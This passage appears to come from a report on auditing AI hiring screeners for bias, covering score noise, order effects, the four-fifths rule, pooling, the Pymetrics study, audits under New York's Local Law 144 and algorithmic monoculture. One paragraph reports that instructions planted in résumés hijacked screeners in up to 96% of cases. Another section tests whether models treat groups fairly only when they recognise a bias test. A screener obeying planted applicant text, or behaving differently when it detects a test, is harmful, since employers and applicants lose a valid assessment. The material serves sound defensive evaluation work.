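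An employer that tests many traits also has to expect false alarms. If it makes ten independent comparisons and no bias exists, it still has a 40% chance of at least one significant result at the 5% level. Yashwant and colleagues adjust for this with the Benjamini–Hochberg method, which limits the expected share of false alarms among the significant results.

Another safeguard is to plant a known bias and check whether the test detects it. Vohra and Ravikiran did this with rankings of emergency patients, listing four cases in each request. They measured a planted disadvantage of 0.5 places as 0.48 and one of 0.25 as 0.19, but could not reliably distinguish disadvantages of 0.1 or less from zero.

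The researchers also caught an error in their own design. In the part of the experiment that tested a reworded instruction for rating job applicants, Black names appeared on weaker applications than white names did. Black applicants' average rating under the new wording was 0.42 points below white applicants' on a five-point scale, although the original wording had produced almost no difference. But the applications with Black names in that part of the experiment had averaged 2.96 even under the original wording, compared with 3.39 for those with white names. When the researchers compared names on the same applications, the effect of the new wording almost disappeared. A paired test works only if every name appears equally often on every application, including in any subset that the tester analyses separately.

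### Giving the same answer twice

In January and February 2026, the campaign group Privacy International tested two recruitment platforms, Manatal and Talenteria, through free trial accounts. Its *Technical Annex* (2026) explains that staff created ten identical listings for a legal officer and ten for a technologist, then applied to each with the same CV. They also submitted the same CV ten times to a single listing. On Talenteria, they later set rules that rejected applicants who scored below 6 out of 10, sent those between 6 and 9 to an interview, and put those above 9 forward for an offer.

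Privacy International's *Humanless Resources?*, published that July, reports that both platforms gave different scores to identical CVs. On Talenteria, the differences were large enough to decide whether an applicant was interviewed or rejected. Both platforms also gave higher scores to CVs that ChatGPT had written from the job advertisement, even though those CVs left out the names of the applicant's employers and university.

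In its published reply, Talenteria (2026) accepted that scores may vary somewhat and pointed out that human reviewers also disagree about the same CV. It said it had since moved from OpenAI's GPT-4 generation to the GPT-5 family, based its scoring more closely on each job's requirements, and let recruiters override scores. It denied favouring CVs because they were written by AI, but acknowledged that a CV closely tailored to the advertisement may appear to fit better because it shares more words with the advertisement.

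The comparison with human reviewers is reasonable, but the company also promotes its software as a way to apply the same criteria to everyone, and unstable scores undermine that claim. The investigation covered only two real people and two jobs, and it did not compare demographic groups. It shows that the problem occurred in commercial products but does not measure how common it is.

Newer models have not eliminated it. *Fast, Cheap, and Fair?* (Ul Haq, Rigoni and colleagues, 2026) ran 572 unchanged CVs through four systems seven times. Two were general-purpose language models, GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6.1 Sol. The other two, JEV and Laya, were decision models, which return probabilities for a fixed set of answers instead of writing text.

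| System | Fit/no-fit answers that differed from the CV's usual one | Top-five places that changed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 5.6% | 29.6% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 1.7% | 18.3% |
| JEV | 0.7% | 2.9% |
| Laya | 0% | 0% |

The second column compares each run's five highest-ranked CVs with the five that had the highest average score. Shortlists changed much more than individual answers because candidates near the cut-off have similar scores, and the language models' coarser scores produced more ties there. An employer can't fix this by setting the temperature to zero, because these models accept only the default temperature when reasoning is on.

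Such noise can look like discrimination. When the researchers added a line to the CV saying that the applicant was Asian, half of the people in GPT-6 Luna's original top five lost their places. A line saying that the applicant was white displaced 39%, and repeating the request unchanged displaced about 30%. Neither language model showed a statistically significant demographic effect on scores or ranks.

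Noise can also hide discrimination. If each CV has a 5.6% chance of an unusual answer, as many as 11% of pairs of identical CVs will get different answers by chance, so the tester needs far more pairs. JEV was consistent enough to detect effects of less than 0.4 points on a 100-point scale, which GPT-6 Luna's noise would have hidden.

Running the same file through a screener repeatedly is not enough, because a screener that gives the same answer every time can still respond to irrelevant information. Laya gave identical answers in all seven runs, yet adding a name or a demographic line displaced 12% to 24% of its top five. Webster cites an audit by Rhea and colleagues in which the results of two commercial personality-prediction tools, Humantic AI and Crystal, changed substantially with details such as the résumé's file format.

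Repeating each test and averaging the scores helps separate bias from noise. But if the employer scores each real applicant only once, the average makes the screener look more consistent than it will be in use. The tester should report both the average difference between groups and the share of individual decisions that change on a second run.

### Ties, order and wording

Test results also depend on whether the screener is allowed to declare a tie. Chen and Xiao gave nine open models résumés that differed only in a section on interests and community activities. This section suggested one of five ethnic or cultural backgrounds, or none. The models compared each résumé with a version that left the section out.

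When the instruction forbade ties, the models overwhelmingly picked whichever candidate came first. They also preferred a neutral version of the section to any that suggested a background, which Chen and Xiao interpret as a preference for a more complete résumé. Between the neutral and Anglo versions, the selection-rate ratio was 0.39, less than half the four-fifths threshold. When the instruction allowed ties, seven of the nine models declared a tie in at least 94% of comparisons, and the apparent disparity disappeared.

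Chen and Xiao call the 0.39 figure spurious. It is a poor measure of what the models would do if they could call candidates equal, but an employer with five interview slots has to break ties. If the live system will force a choice, the test should too, and it should present every pair in both orders to show which candidates win only because they are listed first. The employer should also shuffle real applications, because if they are listed alphabetically, a preference for the first candidate could favor some groups of surnames.

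The form of judgement requested also affects the results. *Can AI Judge You?* (Roy, Majumdar and Deb, 2026) tested four models on 210 résumés for 14 jobs, using six forms of judgement that included pass/fail decisions, numerical scores and comparisons. Scores generally reflected changes in qualifications better than pass/fail decisions did. When the models compared two résumés, the order of presentation significantly affected the result. The study found little or no bias from names, including Indian surnames associated with caste.

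Rewording an instruction can greatly change one model's results while barely changing the average across models. Castleman and colleagues describe their results as similar across prompts, and a human rewording lowered average criterion validity by only 0.06. But Gemma 3 12B's score fell from 0.96 to 0.69, and the rate at which it declined to choose between equal candidates rose from 37% to 89%. When a language model reworded the instruction, Claude Sonnet 4 declined to choose 72% of the time, down from 95%. An employer should test the exact instruction it plans to use and retest after any edit.

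Applicants can also put instructions to the screener in their résumés. When Roy and colleagues tested this, about 96% of the instructions succeeded in the worst case. Telling the model which text came from the applicant, and that this text had no authority over the rules, reduced the rate to below 6%. A test set should include résumés with such instructions, because a screener that follows them can't validly assess applicants who know to add them.

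### Recognising a test

A model could treat groups equally only when it detects a bias test. Vohra and Ravikiran looked for this in hiring. Their models usually detected a test when applications differed only in a name or a hobby, and always ranked such applications equally. The experiment can't establish whether detection or the matching content caused the equal rankings, because the two always occurred together.

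The disguised version, in which the applicants also differed in quality, is more informative because a hidden racial preference should have appeared there. After the researchers added 12,000 placements from disguised rankings, the difference between Black and white applicants was 0.008 places out of four, and the data ruled out a penalty for Black names larger than about 0.05. These five models showed no sign of a name-based bias that only a disguised test could reveal.

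The concern is still reasonable. In Lukk's study of charitable aid, which Vohra and Ravikiran were following up, disparities grew several times larger when the test was disguised. Measuring whether models recognize a test is also difficult. When Vohra and Ravikiran offered a list of possible purposes that included a fairness test, the models chose it for 70% of disguised comparisons, but also for 74% of comparisons with no demographic contrast. When the models answered in their own words, they mentioned a test of fairness or bias in only 2% and 5% of these cases, so the list had largely prompted their choice.

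### Questioning software instead of a person

All these tests rely on an investigator's ability to change one feature of an application, run the software again and see whether the decision changes. This doesn't require reading the code, which wouldn't reveal the effect anyway. A recruiter shown the same application again under another name can't be expected to give an untainted answer. According to *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms*, people may also lie about why they rejected someone, or may not know.

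An investigator can also trace a disparity to its source, which might be the outcome the developer chose, the inputs, the training data, or a difference between groups that existed before anyone applied. The paper distinguishes the "screener", which scores applicants, from the "trainer", the procedure that produced it. Running the screener shows whether a trait affects a score, but an investigator may need the trainer and its data to explain why.

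The argument therefore holds only if the law requires developers to store every component of the system, including the training data, and make it available for examination and experiment. Without these safeguards, according to the paper, discrimination could become even harder to detect than it is now.

Employers that use a commercial language model can change an application and resubmit it, but they usually can't inspect the training data or the post-training that shaped the model's preferences. Because the model's answers vary, they may have to repeat each request many times. Asking the model to explain its decisions is a poor substitute for inspecting its training, since Roy and colleagues found that the reasons models gave often didn't match their decisions.

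Software also changes quickly. Talenteria releases a new version about once a month, so test results from January may not hold for the version used in June. For each decision, an employer can at least save the application, the instruction, the settings, the model's version and its answer. But nobody can rerun the decision if the supplier has since withdrawn that version.

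## Checking real outcomes, job by job and across employers

A screener that passes every test on made-up applications can still reject one group far more often than another once real people apply, because real applicants don't come in matched pairs. To find disparate impact, an employer has to look at its records of whom the software advanced, and the result depends heavily on how the employer combines them.

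### The four-fifths rule

The impact ratio is one group's selection rate divided by that of the most-selected group. If software advances 50% of group A and 30% of group B, the ratio for B is 0.3 / 0.5 = 0.6. American regulators treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of "adverse impact", provided the difference is too large to put down to chance. The usual check is a z-test:

z = (s₁ − s₂) / √(p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)),

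where s₁ and s₂ are the two selection rates, n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of applicants, and p is the selection rate for both groups together. If the software treated the groups alike, z would be further from zero than 1.96 only about 5% of the time.

With 100 applicants in each group, rates of 50% and 30% give a z of 2.9, so the job fails both parts of the check. With 30 in each group, the same rates give a z of only 1.6, so the employer can't rule out chance. It would need at least 47 applicants in each group to do that.

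Large employers have the opposite problem. If 10,000 people from each group apply and the software advances 50% of one group and 45% of the other, z is about 7. The difference is almost certainly not due to chance, but the ratio of the two rates is 0.9, so the difference passes the four-fifths rule.

### How pooling hides a disparity

Suppose an employer uses the same software for two jobs, and 100 people from each group apply for each.

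| | Group A advanced | Group B advanced | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job 1 | 50 of 100 | 30 of 100 | 0.6 |
| Job 2 | 30 of 100 | 50 of 100 | 0.6 |
| Both jobs together | 80 of 200 | 80 of 200 | 1.0 |

Each job fails the check on its own, but the pooled ratio is perfect. If group B had advanced at group A's rate in job 1, 20 more of its members would have advanced. The same is true of group A at group B's rate in job 2. The members of group B who lost out in job 1 don't benefit when other members of their group advance in job 2.

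Pooling results across jobs can hide a disparity without reversing it. Suppose ten equally large jobs each advance 50% of group A. If nine of them also advance 50% of group B but the tenth advances only 30%, the pooled ratio of group B's rate to group A's is still 0.96.

Pooling can also cause a false alarm. Suppose 60% of applicants from each group advance for one job and 20% from each group advance for another. Groups A and B each have 100 applicants. In group A, 80 apply for the first job and 20 for the second, while in group B, 20 apply for the first and 80 for the second. The pooled rates are then 52% for group A and 28% for group B, a ratio of 0.54.

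### Four million applications to one vendor

*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) is the largest study of real screening decisions. Pymetrics, which scores applicants on how they play online games, gave the researchers its records from December 2018 to December 2022. These cover 4,197,168 applications from 3,372,132 people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers.

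Applicants played 12 or 16 games designed to measure traits such as risk-taking, processing speed and altruism. For each client, Pymetrics trained a model to distinguish at least 50 of the client's current employees in the role from random people in its database. The model scored each applicant between 0 and 1, and the software recommended those above 0.5. The model's objective was therefore a proxy, resemblance to existing staff, which reflects how well people work only if the client chose good employees as examples.

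Pymetrics also adjusted its models for fairness. In a white paper, Pymetrics (2023) promised to "proactively debias each of our algorithms". *Auditing the pymetrics Model Generation Process*, by Wilson, Mislove and colleagues, reports that the company's stated procedure was to test each model against the four-fifths rule before using it, and to retrain it if necessary.

Across all applications, the software met that standard. It recommended 58.3% of white applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants, a ratio of 0.90. Bommasani and colleagues then separately checked each position where at least 30 applicants had reported their race. The table counts a position as flagged if its ratio was below 0.8 and the difference was statistically significant after correcting for the number of positions tested.

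| Group | Recommended overall | Positions flagged | Applications sent to flagged positions | Recommendations lost there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 52.5% | 82 of 772 (10.62%) | 39,986 (25.87%) | 11,513 |
| Asian | 53.3% | 47 of 883 (5.32%) | 115,317 (14.74%) | 29,320 |
| Hispanic | 56.8% | 6 of 748 (0.80%) | 2,081 (1.56%) | 647 |
| White | 58.3% | 4 of 877 (0.46%) | 5,232 (0.82%) | 1,519 |

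The last column estimates how many more applicants the software would have recommended at the rate of the most-selected group in each flagged position.

The 25.87% is the share of Black applicants' applications that went to flagged positions, and many of those applications still ended in a recommendation. The lost recommendations amount to 7.45% of all applications from Black applicants. Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection*, a summary by the researchers, gives the 25.87% as 26% of Black applicants rather than of their applications. The paper's figure for Black applicants who applied to at least one flagged position is 30.70%.

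Flagged positions accounted for a larger share of applications than of positions. This may be partly because a significance test detects a disparity more easily when more people apply. Positions with few applicants could therefore have gone unflagged despite equally large disparities.

Grouping the positions by occupation again hid nearly all of the disparity. In computing and mathematics, 16.7% of positions were flagged for Black applicants, but the occupation's combined ratio was 0.81, just above the 0.8 threshold. Architecture and engineering was the only occupation with combined ratios below 0.8, at 0.65 for Black applicants and 0.79 for Asian applicants, and it contained only a handful of positions.

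Sex made much less difference, with 17 positions flagged for women and one for men. But among people who gave both their race and sex, 43.8% of Black women's applications and 35.4% of Black men's went to flagged positions. These shares are higher partly because the test compares each group with the one that has the highest selection rate, and dividing applicants into more groups tends to raise that rate.

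### Why earlier checks found little

Researchers at Pymetrics previously reported no disparity large enough to prompt scrutiny under US federal guidelines, but they combined applications from all positions and employers. Bommasani and colleagues found a similar result when they pooled the data. They disagree with the company about whether to pool it, since the guidelines apply to each job separately.

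Sarah Bana, one of the researchers, also told Smith (2026), in *Q&A*, that earlier work had covered far fewer positions. She compared the hidden pattern to a model that favours a group for warehouse jobs and disfavours it for finance jobs. Complete reversals appear to have been uncommon, at least between Black and white applicants, because only four positions in the published figures were flagged for white applicants. Mixing the flagged positions with many that passed may have been the main reason the pattern was hidden.

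*Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms*, an earlier outside audit by Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues, inspected seven Pymetrics models and found that the company had constrained them during training to avoid adverse impact. Pymetrics collaborated on the study, funded it and employed four of its eight authors. The findings support the company's account of how it built those models, but they don't show how real applicants for more than a thousand positions later fared.

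Nobody has established why models that passed in training failed in use. Bana suspects that behaviour in the games acts as a proxy feature for race. One game has people inflate balloons to measure their willingness to take risks, and someone living near the poverty line may be more cautious than someone who has always had money. The employees who served as examples may also have come from workforces with little diversity. Bana stressed that the study has no causal evidence for either explanation.

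### Limits and the vendor's response

Lichtenberg (2026), in *Largest study of AI hiring algorithms to date finds 'clear racial disparities'*, reports that Pymetrics' owner, Harver, did not respond to a request for comment. Harver does not appear to have answered the findings publicly since. Pymetrics voluntarily gave the researchers its data under an agreement that let it remove confidential information but not block publication, and few hiring vendors have allowed this.

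About 60% of applicants had no recorded race. Bommasani and colleagues expect their count of affected people to be too low, because they left these applicants out and could not test positions where too few people reported their race. But the selection rates could be wrong in either direction if applicants who reported their race differed from those who didn't.

The data also don't show what employers did with the recommendations. The researchers assume that a "do not recommend" usually led to rejection, which is plausible for positions with an average of 2,404 applications. But some clients used finer bands, and recruiters could overrule the software. The four-fifths rule may not apply to the many applicants who lived outside the United States.

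The researchers had no measure of how well applicants would have done the job, so they can't say whether the flagged models selected good employees or whether a fairer model would have worked as well. The finding that recommendation rates differed by race doesn't depend on such a measure, but without one it's unclear how much of the difference an employer could justify. The findings also may not apply to résumé screeners or language models, which use different information.

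### When a fairness measure becomes the target

Any fairness measure that a developer optimises is also a proxy objective, and the pooled impact ratio is a particularly weak one. Suppose an employer can choose between two screeners for two equally popular jobs. The first advances 50% of group A and 42% of group B for both jobs, so its ratio is 0.84 in each job and overall. The second produces the reversed rates in the earlier table, with a ratio of 0.6 in each job but 1.0 overall. A developer who maximises the pooled ratio will choose the second screener, although it treats the groups less equally in both jobs. The measure is therefore hackable, as Skalse and colleagues define the term.

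A model can also pass by chance. Suppose every version of a model would recommend 60% of white applicants and 45% of Black applicants in the long run, a true ratio of 0.75. The developer tests each version on 100 people from each group and retrains whenever the measured ratio is below 0.8. About a third of versions will pass by luck. If the test results are independent, there is an 85% chance that at least one of the first five versions passes, even though its true ratio is still 0.75.

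This is the regressional form of Goodhart's law, because the developer selects partly for luck. It could explain some of the gap between Pymetrics' checks and its results in use, but the researchers could not see how the company developed its models. A developer can guard against it by testing the chosen version on new data.

Checking each job separately is better, but it can still miss a disparity if the employer splits one job into several postings. Suppose 60 people from each group apply for one job and the software advances 50% of group A and 30% of group B. The z value is 2.2, which is significant. If the employer splits the job into two equal postings with the same pass rates, each has a z value of 1.6 and neither is flagged. A company that advertises the same work separately in every branch could avoid being flagged this way without intending to hide anything.

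An employer can reduce the distortion from pooling applicants across postings by comparing applicants within each posting, then combining those differences for postings that use the same model for the same work. It should also report how many people the disparity affected in each job, in both directions, so that gains in one job don't cancel out losses in another.

### New York City's required audits

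New York City's Local Law 144 of 2021 requires employers to have an independent auditor check automated hiring tools for bias every year and to publish a summary. The audit must report impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two.

Pymetrics' *Understanding Your Assessment* contains one such audit, dated July 2025. The audit firm BABL AI examined 2024 results from the game-based platform, which Harver now runs. The selection rate was the share of applicants who scored above the 50th percentile on their model. Black applicants had the highest rate, at 59.0%, followed by white applicants at 57.1%, Hispanic applicants at 54.2% and Asian applicants at 53.9%. The lowest rate was therefore 0.91 times the highest, and the platform passed.

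The audit is consistent with the findings for 2018 to 2022, since the models and the applicants may have changed. But it doesn't show that the problem has gone away, because it gives only one ratio per group across all models. The platform's pooled results from the earlier period would also have cleared the 0.8 threshold, even though more than a tenth of the positions tested were flagged for Black applicants.

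According to Bommasani and colleagues, the city's guidance appears to encourage this. It lets a vendor give an auditor data from many employers, and its sample calculation seems to merge the data without separating positions.

The audit leaves out a good deal more:

- **Most of the applicants.** Race was unknown for 317,513 of 474,711 people, or 67%, and the racial ratios exclude them.
- **Other protected traits.** Age and disability are among the characteristics that the audit didn't cover, and the law doesn't require it to.
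- **Stricter selection.** The platform also has a "Highly Recommend" band, but the audit tested only the default threshold for "Recommend". The same bias can do more harm at a higher cut-off.
- **Validity.** A ratio near 1.0 doesn't show that the software picks people who can do the job.

Harver carried out the bias tests itself. BABL AI inspected documents and samples of the data, interviewed staff and observed some of the analysis. BABL AI wrote in its report that the audit "did not certify that the model is 'bias-free'". Harver's accompanying summary presents the result as "ensuring that our tools are fair and unbiased". An applicant who read only the summary would get a much stronger assurance than the auditor gave.

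The published audits also reveal little about how many employers comply. Bommasani and colleagues cite research on "null compliance", in which employers decide for themselves whether the law covers them. If an employer has published no audit, an outsider can't tell whether it uses no such software, believes its software falls outside the law, or is breaking the law. BABL AI likewise declines to say in its report whether the platform is covered, and audits it only "as though" it were.

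This discretion could make the published ratios look better than typical ones. An employer that expects a poor result has more reason to decide that the law doesn't apply to it. There is no direct evidence of how often this happens.

### When competitors share an algorithm

An employer that checks each of its jobs still sees only its own decisions, but applicants are affected by the combined decisions of all the employers. If those employers use the same or similar software, they can make mistakes about the same people. This problem is called algorithmic monoculture. The term comes from farming, where one disease can destroy a whole region's crop if every field contains the same plant.

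The economic argument comes from a 2021 paper by Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan, *Algorithmic monoculture and social welfare*. In their model, as *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) describes it, firms take turns hiring, and each picks the highest-ranked candidate still available. Firms that share an algorithm rank everyone in the same order. Kleinberg and Raghavan showed that sharing an algorithm can lower the overall quality of hiring even when the algorithm is more accurate than each firm's own recruiters.

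Suppose two firms each hire one person from the same three candidates, one strong and two equally weak. An algorithm ranks the strong candidate first 60% of the time and each weak candidate first 20% of the time. A recruiter ranks the strong candidate first 50% of the time and each weak candidate first 25% of the time. Recruiters at different firms make independent mistakes, and a coin toss decides which firm hires first.

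| Method | First firm's chance of hiring the strong candidate | Second firm's chance of hiring the strong candidate | Chance that either does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both use recruiters | 50% | 31.25% | 81.25% |
| Both use the algorithm | 60% | 20% | 80% |

When both firms use recruiters, the second firm takes a fresh look at a strong candidate whom the first one missed. There is no fresh look when both use the algorithm, because the second firm takes the next name on the same list.

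Each firm would still choose the algorithm. Before the coin toss, a firm with a recruiter has a 40.6% chance of hiring the strong candidate if its competitor also uses a recruiter, and switching to the algorithm raises this to 47.5%. If its competitor already uses the algorithm, switching raises its chance from 37.5% to 40%. Both firms therefore switch, and each then has a 40% chance, slightly lower than the 40.6% it had when both used recruiters.

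The loss in this example is small, and a sufficiently accurate algorithm would remove it. An applicant rejected by one firm in the model may also still find a job at another. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* points out that once the first firm has hired its favourite, the next firm chooses from a different pool, so it may hire someone the first rejected. If the firms fill every vacancy, sharing an algorithm affects who gets the jobs but doesn't change the number of people hired.

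If software applies a fixed cut-off, though, an applicant who falls below it doesn't move up when stronger candidates accept jobs elsewhere, and may fall below similar cut-offs at other firms.

### Systemic rejection in the Pymetrics data

Systemic rejection occurs when every employer a person applies to rejects them. Bommasani and colleagues looked for it in the records of more than 500,000 people who had applied to several positions, counting a "do not recommend" as a rejection. They found that 10% of those who applied to four positions were rejected for all four, and 4% of those who applied to ten were rejected for all ten.

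Some people would be rejected from every position they applied for even if every decision were independent. The average position rejected 41.8% of its applicants, so the chance of four independent rejections is about 0.418⁴, or 3%. For ten, it is about 0.02%. The researchers calculated a more careful baseline from each position's rejection rate, and the actual rate of systemic rejection was higher than this baseline at every number of applications.

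The 4% represents only about 21 people, because just 522 applicants applied to exactly ten positions. The 10% represents roughly 3,600 people, so it is better evidence of a widespread pattern.

Different companies shared 42 of the models, so a person who applied to two companies with the same model could receive the same score twice. More often, the models differed but used the same information about an applicant. Pymetrics stored each applicant's game results and reused them for 330 days, so one poor session could count against someone at several employers. All the models had also learned to distinguish employees from people drawn at random from the same database, which may have made their scores more alike.

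For comparison, the researchers examined the experiment by Kline and colleagues, in which employers made their own decisions about fictitious applicants. The rate of systemic rejection there closely matched the baseline for independent decisions. The researchers suggest that the excess at Pymetrics may be distinctive to centralised screening.

That comparison is weaker than it looks because the experimenters designed the fictitious résumés to be about equally appealing, while real applicants vary. Weak applicants tend to be rejected by many employers, even ones that have nothing in common. Suppose half of applicants are strong and have a 20% chance of rejection from each employer, while the other half have a 64% chance. The average rejection rate is then 42%, almost the same as at Pymetrics. With four independent employers, 8.5% of applicants would be rejected by all four, which is nearly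 three times the simple baseline and not far from the 10% observed.

This doesn't prove that differences in merit explain the result. The same mixture would produce only 0.6% over ten applications, not the actual 4%, although a small group of very weak applicants could account for the difference. Bommasani and colleagues acknowledge that they lack data on applicants' quality and that this affects the finding. The study shows that rejections cluster on the same people, but not how many of those rejections were mistakes or would have disappeared if employers had used a mixture of vendors.

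The researchers also asked Pymetrics to run a random sample of applicants through 495 of its models. Of the 939 people with usable results, nobody was rejected by every model, and the least successful person got 52 recommendations. Some applicants would still have had to search for much longer, and a recommendation only gets an applicant in front of a recruiter. When the researchers simulated people applying more widely to related positions, it took 25 applications to reduce the chance of systemic rejection below 0.1%, compared with ten if the decisions had been independent.

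### Language models that agree

Employers that buy language models from different developers may still end up with similar screeners, because developers train on overlapping text with similar methods. *Monocultural Biases*, the 2026 study that compared language models before and after post-training, measured how much this similarity leads screeners to reject the same people.

The researchers used ten open models from ten developers, each small enough to run on a single graphics processor. They constructed 760 pairs of applicants across 76 occupations, mostly from job titles, degrees and skills in real career profiles. For one applicant in each pair, they made eight versions with the same qualifications but different combinations of race, sex and age. Names indicated race and sex, and the graduation year indicated whether the applicant was 35 or under, or 45 or over. Each model chose between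 the two applicants 20 times, and each applicant was listed first half the time.

An applicant counted as systemically excluded if at least nine of the ten models chose them in fewer than half of the trials. The share of applicants excluded this way rose from 5.6% before post-training to 17.3% afterwards.

If ten models each picked between two applicants at random, about 1% of applicants would lose in at least nine of them. If all ten models always agreed, about half would, because every comparison has a loser. The post-trained models therefore agreed far more than chance would produce, but were far from unanimous. An "excluded" applicant had lost to only one rival for one vacancy and might have beaten someone else, so the 17.3% is not an estimate of how many people would be rejected for every job.

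The exclusion rate also depends on the question models are asked. When the researchers asked them to rate one applicant at a time from 1 to 10, the rate ranged across groups from 0.4% to 0.9% before post-training and from 47% to 55% afterwards. Exclusion rose here too, but by a very different amount.

### Agreement on merit and shared bias

Two recruiters can both reject an applicant for being unqualified without sharing a prejudice. The researchers used the eight versions of each applicant to separate this kind of agreement from shared bias. To measure agreement on everything except demographics, they averaged each model's decisions across all eight versions and compared the averages between models. To measure shared bias, they took the difference between a model's decision on each version and its decision on the young white man with the same qualifications, then compared those differences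 between models.

Post-training raised the average correlation between models by 0.377 on the first measure and by 0.092 on the second. Most of the rise in exclusion therefore came from something other than demographic bias. Better judgement probably caused part of the rise, because the match between an applicant's qualifications and the job explained 16.5% of the variation in decisions after post-training, up from 9.3%.

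That still leaves most of the variation unexplained. Models could also agree because they give higher scores to the same universities or job titles, even when these have little to do with performance. The first measure would include this agreement, so it is an upper limit on agreement about merit.

Shared bias explains the differences between groups, because the versions were otherwise identical. Age mattered most. After post-training, the exclusion rate averaged 20.1% for older applicants and 14.5% for younger ones. Across all eight combinations of race, sex and age, it ranged from 12.2% to 21.7%, compared with 2.9% to 8.3% before. The gap between the best- and worst-treated groups grew from 5.4 to 9.5 percentage points, but the ratio between their rates fell from almost three to less than two, because exclusion rose for every group.

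All ten post-trained models chose older applicants less often, by between 1.2 and 12.7 points. Post-training made the penalty worse in eight of them, and the average change was 3.6 points. This consistency makes age bias a particular concern in a monoculture. An older applicant who faces prejudice from one human employer may avoid it at another, but is less likely to avoid it across ten models with the same bias.

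Olmo 3's developer publishes versions of the model from each stage of training. Across these versions, the age penalty grew from about 5 points to about 10 during supervised fine-tuning, when a model learns from examples of good answers. Later stages barely changed it. Supervised fine-tuning also improved the model's response to qualifications the most, so skipping it would not be a sensible remedy. This evidence comes from only one family of models.

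The profiles were short lists of facts instead of full résumés, with no employment dates. A model could have read an early graduation year beside an ordinary job title as a sign of slow career progress. That would still penalise people for their age, but a fuller work history might reduce the effect. The researchers also didn't test the large commercial models that many employers use.

Whether employers should use a wider variety of models depends partly on whether rejections reflect merit or bias. If several models reject someone for lacking a necessary skill, more variety will mainly make decisions less accurate. If they reject someone because of a graduation year, variety gives that applicant another chance, though correcting the bias would help more.

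An employer can't distinguish these cases using only its own rejection rates. Bana advises letting a random subset of applicants through the first stage to see how they do, and repeating this regularly as the work changes. If applicants whom the software would have rejected do as well as the others, its low scores were wrong. To find out whether the same people are being rejected everywhere, someone would also have to link records across employers. Vendors are among the few organisations that already hold such records.

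## Correcting the filter and reviewing its decisions

An employer that finds its screening agent is rejecting the wrong candidates can correct the software, have people check its decisions, or do both. Changing the target or the data addresses the cause, so it makes sense to do that first and adjust the shortlist only if a bias remains.

### Changing the target

The health-care software selected far more Black patients when researchers changed what it predicted. *Algorithmic Hiring and Diversity* (Parasurama and Ipeirotis, 2025) describes four options for what a hiring model can learn from: recruiters' past decisions, hiring managers' judgements, employees' later performance, or performance and managers' judgements together.

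Parasurama and Ipeirotis recommend a screening model that predicts performance well but agrees with the hiring manager as little as possible. The manager has the final say and will assess everyone on the shortlist anyway, so a model that imitates her adds little information about them.

A new target helps only if the employer has a better measure than the current one. Performance data also take months or years to collect, and they cover only the people the employer hired.

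### Reweighting the data

If the records contain too few people from one group, the developer can give each of them more weight. Suppose recruiters interview 50 of 100 applicants with conventional careers, and 20 pass. They also interview 10 of 100 applicants with unconventional careers, and 5 pass. Inverse propensity weighting gives each interviewee a weight of 1 divided by their chance of being interviewed, so an interviewee with a conventional career counts as 2 people and one with an unconventional career counts as 10. The two groups then carry equal weight, and the estimated pass rate for all applicants rises from 42% to 45%.

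Parasurama and Ipeirotis used this method on records from eight American technology companies, where managers had judged only about 15% of the applicants. The method assumes that recruiters knew nothing relevant beyond what is in the records, and that every kind of applicant had some chance of an interview. If a filter removed everyone with a six-month employment gap, there are no interviewed applicants from that group to reweight. Reweighting also makes the estimates less stable. In the example, a single interview result changes the pass rate for applicants with unconventional careers by ten percentage points. Reweighting also can't correct biased labels.

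### Searching for a less discriminatory model

Two models can predict equally well and still select very different people. Suppose an employer can choose between two tests, each of which correlates with merit at 0.40. Equal numbers of equally able men and women apply, but men score half a standard deviation higher on one of the tests. If the employer takes the top tenth of scorers on that test, it selects 14.2% of men and 5.8% of women, an impact ratio of 0.41. If it uses the other test, it selects 10% of each. The people selected average 0.70 standard deviations above the mean in merit in both cases, so the employer gives up no merit by using the fairer test.

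According to the Brookings Institution brief, vendors commonly look for such alternatives by building a model, testing it for disparate impact, removing the inputs that contribute to it, and rebuilding. If "lacrosse" is removed, for example, "team" or "sport" might predict success just as well and apply to more people. Finding an alternative used to be expensive because employers had to compare whole assessments, but software can now automate part of the search.

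The search requires data on protected traits, which applicants may not want to give, especially about disability or sexual orientation. It can also discard some useful information, although many vendors say the loss of accuracy is often small.

Similar selection rates can hide unequal accuracy. If a model predicts job performance well for men but picks women at random, it may select both at the same rate, but the women it selects will be more likely than the men to struggle in the job. The brief warns that this could reinforce the stereotypes behind past discrimination. Overall accuracy may not reveal the problem, since a model that is right about everyone in a 95% majority and wrong about everyone else is still 95% accurate. The developer needs inputs that predict success in every group and more examples of successful people from each, which adjusting the finished model does not provide.

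### An equal shortlist of ten

An employer can also leave the scores unchanged and set requirements for the shortlist. For example, the US National Football League's Rooney Rule requires teams to interview at least one ethnic-minority candidate for a head-coaching job.

Suppose 70 men and 30 women apply for a job and the employer wants a shortlist of ten. Merit and random noise follow the same bell curves as in the earlier example of a biased target. The table shows the average merit of the shortlist, in standard deviations above the average applicant, when the score is fair and when it undervalues every woman by 0.5 or 1.

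| Bias against women | Expected women in the ten highest scores | Merit: ten highest scores | Merit: seven men and three women | Merit: five men and five women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 | 1.22 | 1.21 | 1.17 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 1.21 | 1.21 | 1.17 |
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.18 | 1.21 | 1.17 |

The last two columns stay the same because the bias lowers every woman's score equally, which doesn't change how the women rank among themselves.

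With fair scores, equal representation lowers the quality of the shortlist by 0.05 standard deviations, about 4% of the benefit of screening. With a bias of 0.5, the loss is still 0.04, and equal representation improves the shortlist only when the bias exceeds about 1.1. Women are 30% of the pool, so giving them half the places overcorrects for a moderate bias. A shortlist in proportion to the pool loses less quality when scores are fair, and the loss disappears at a bias of a little over 0.5.

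Employers seldom know how biased their scores are, but this example shows that a constraint may do little harm even when it is unnecessary. The result depends on the two groups being equally able. The law also limits how far employers may consider group membership.

### Why equal shortlists need not give equal hires

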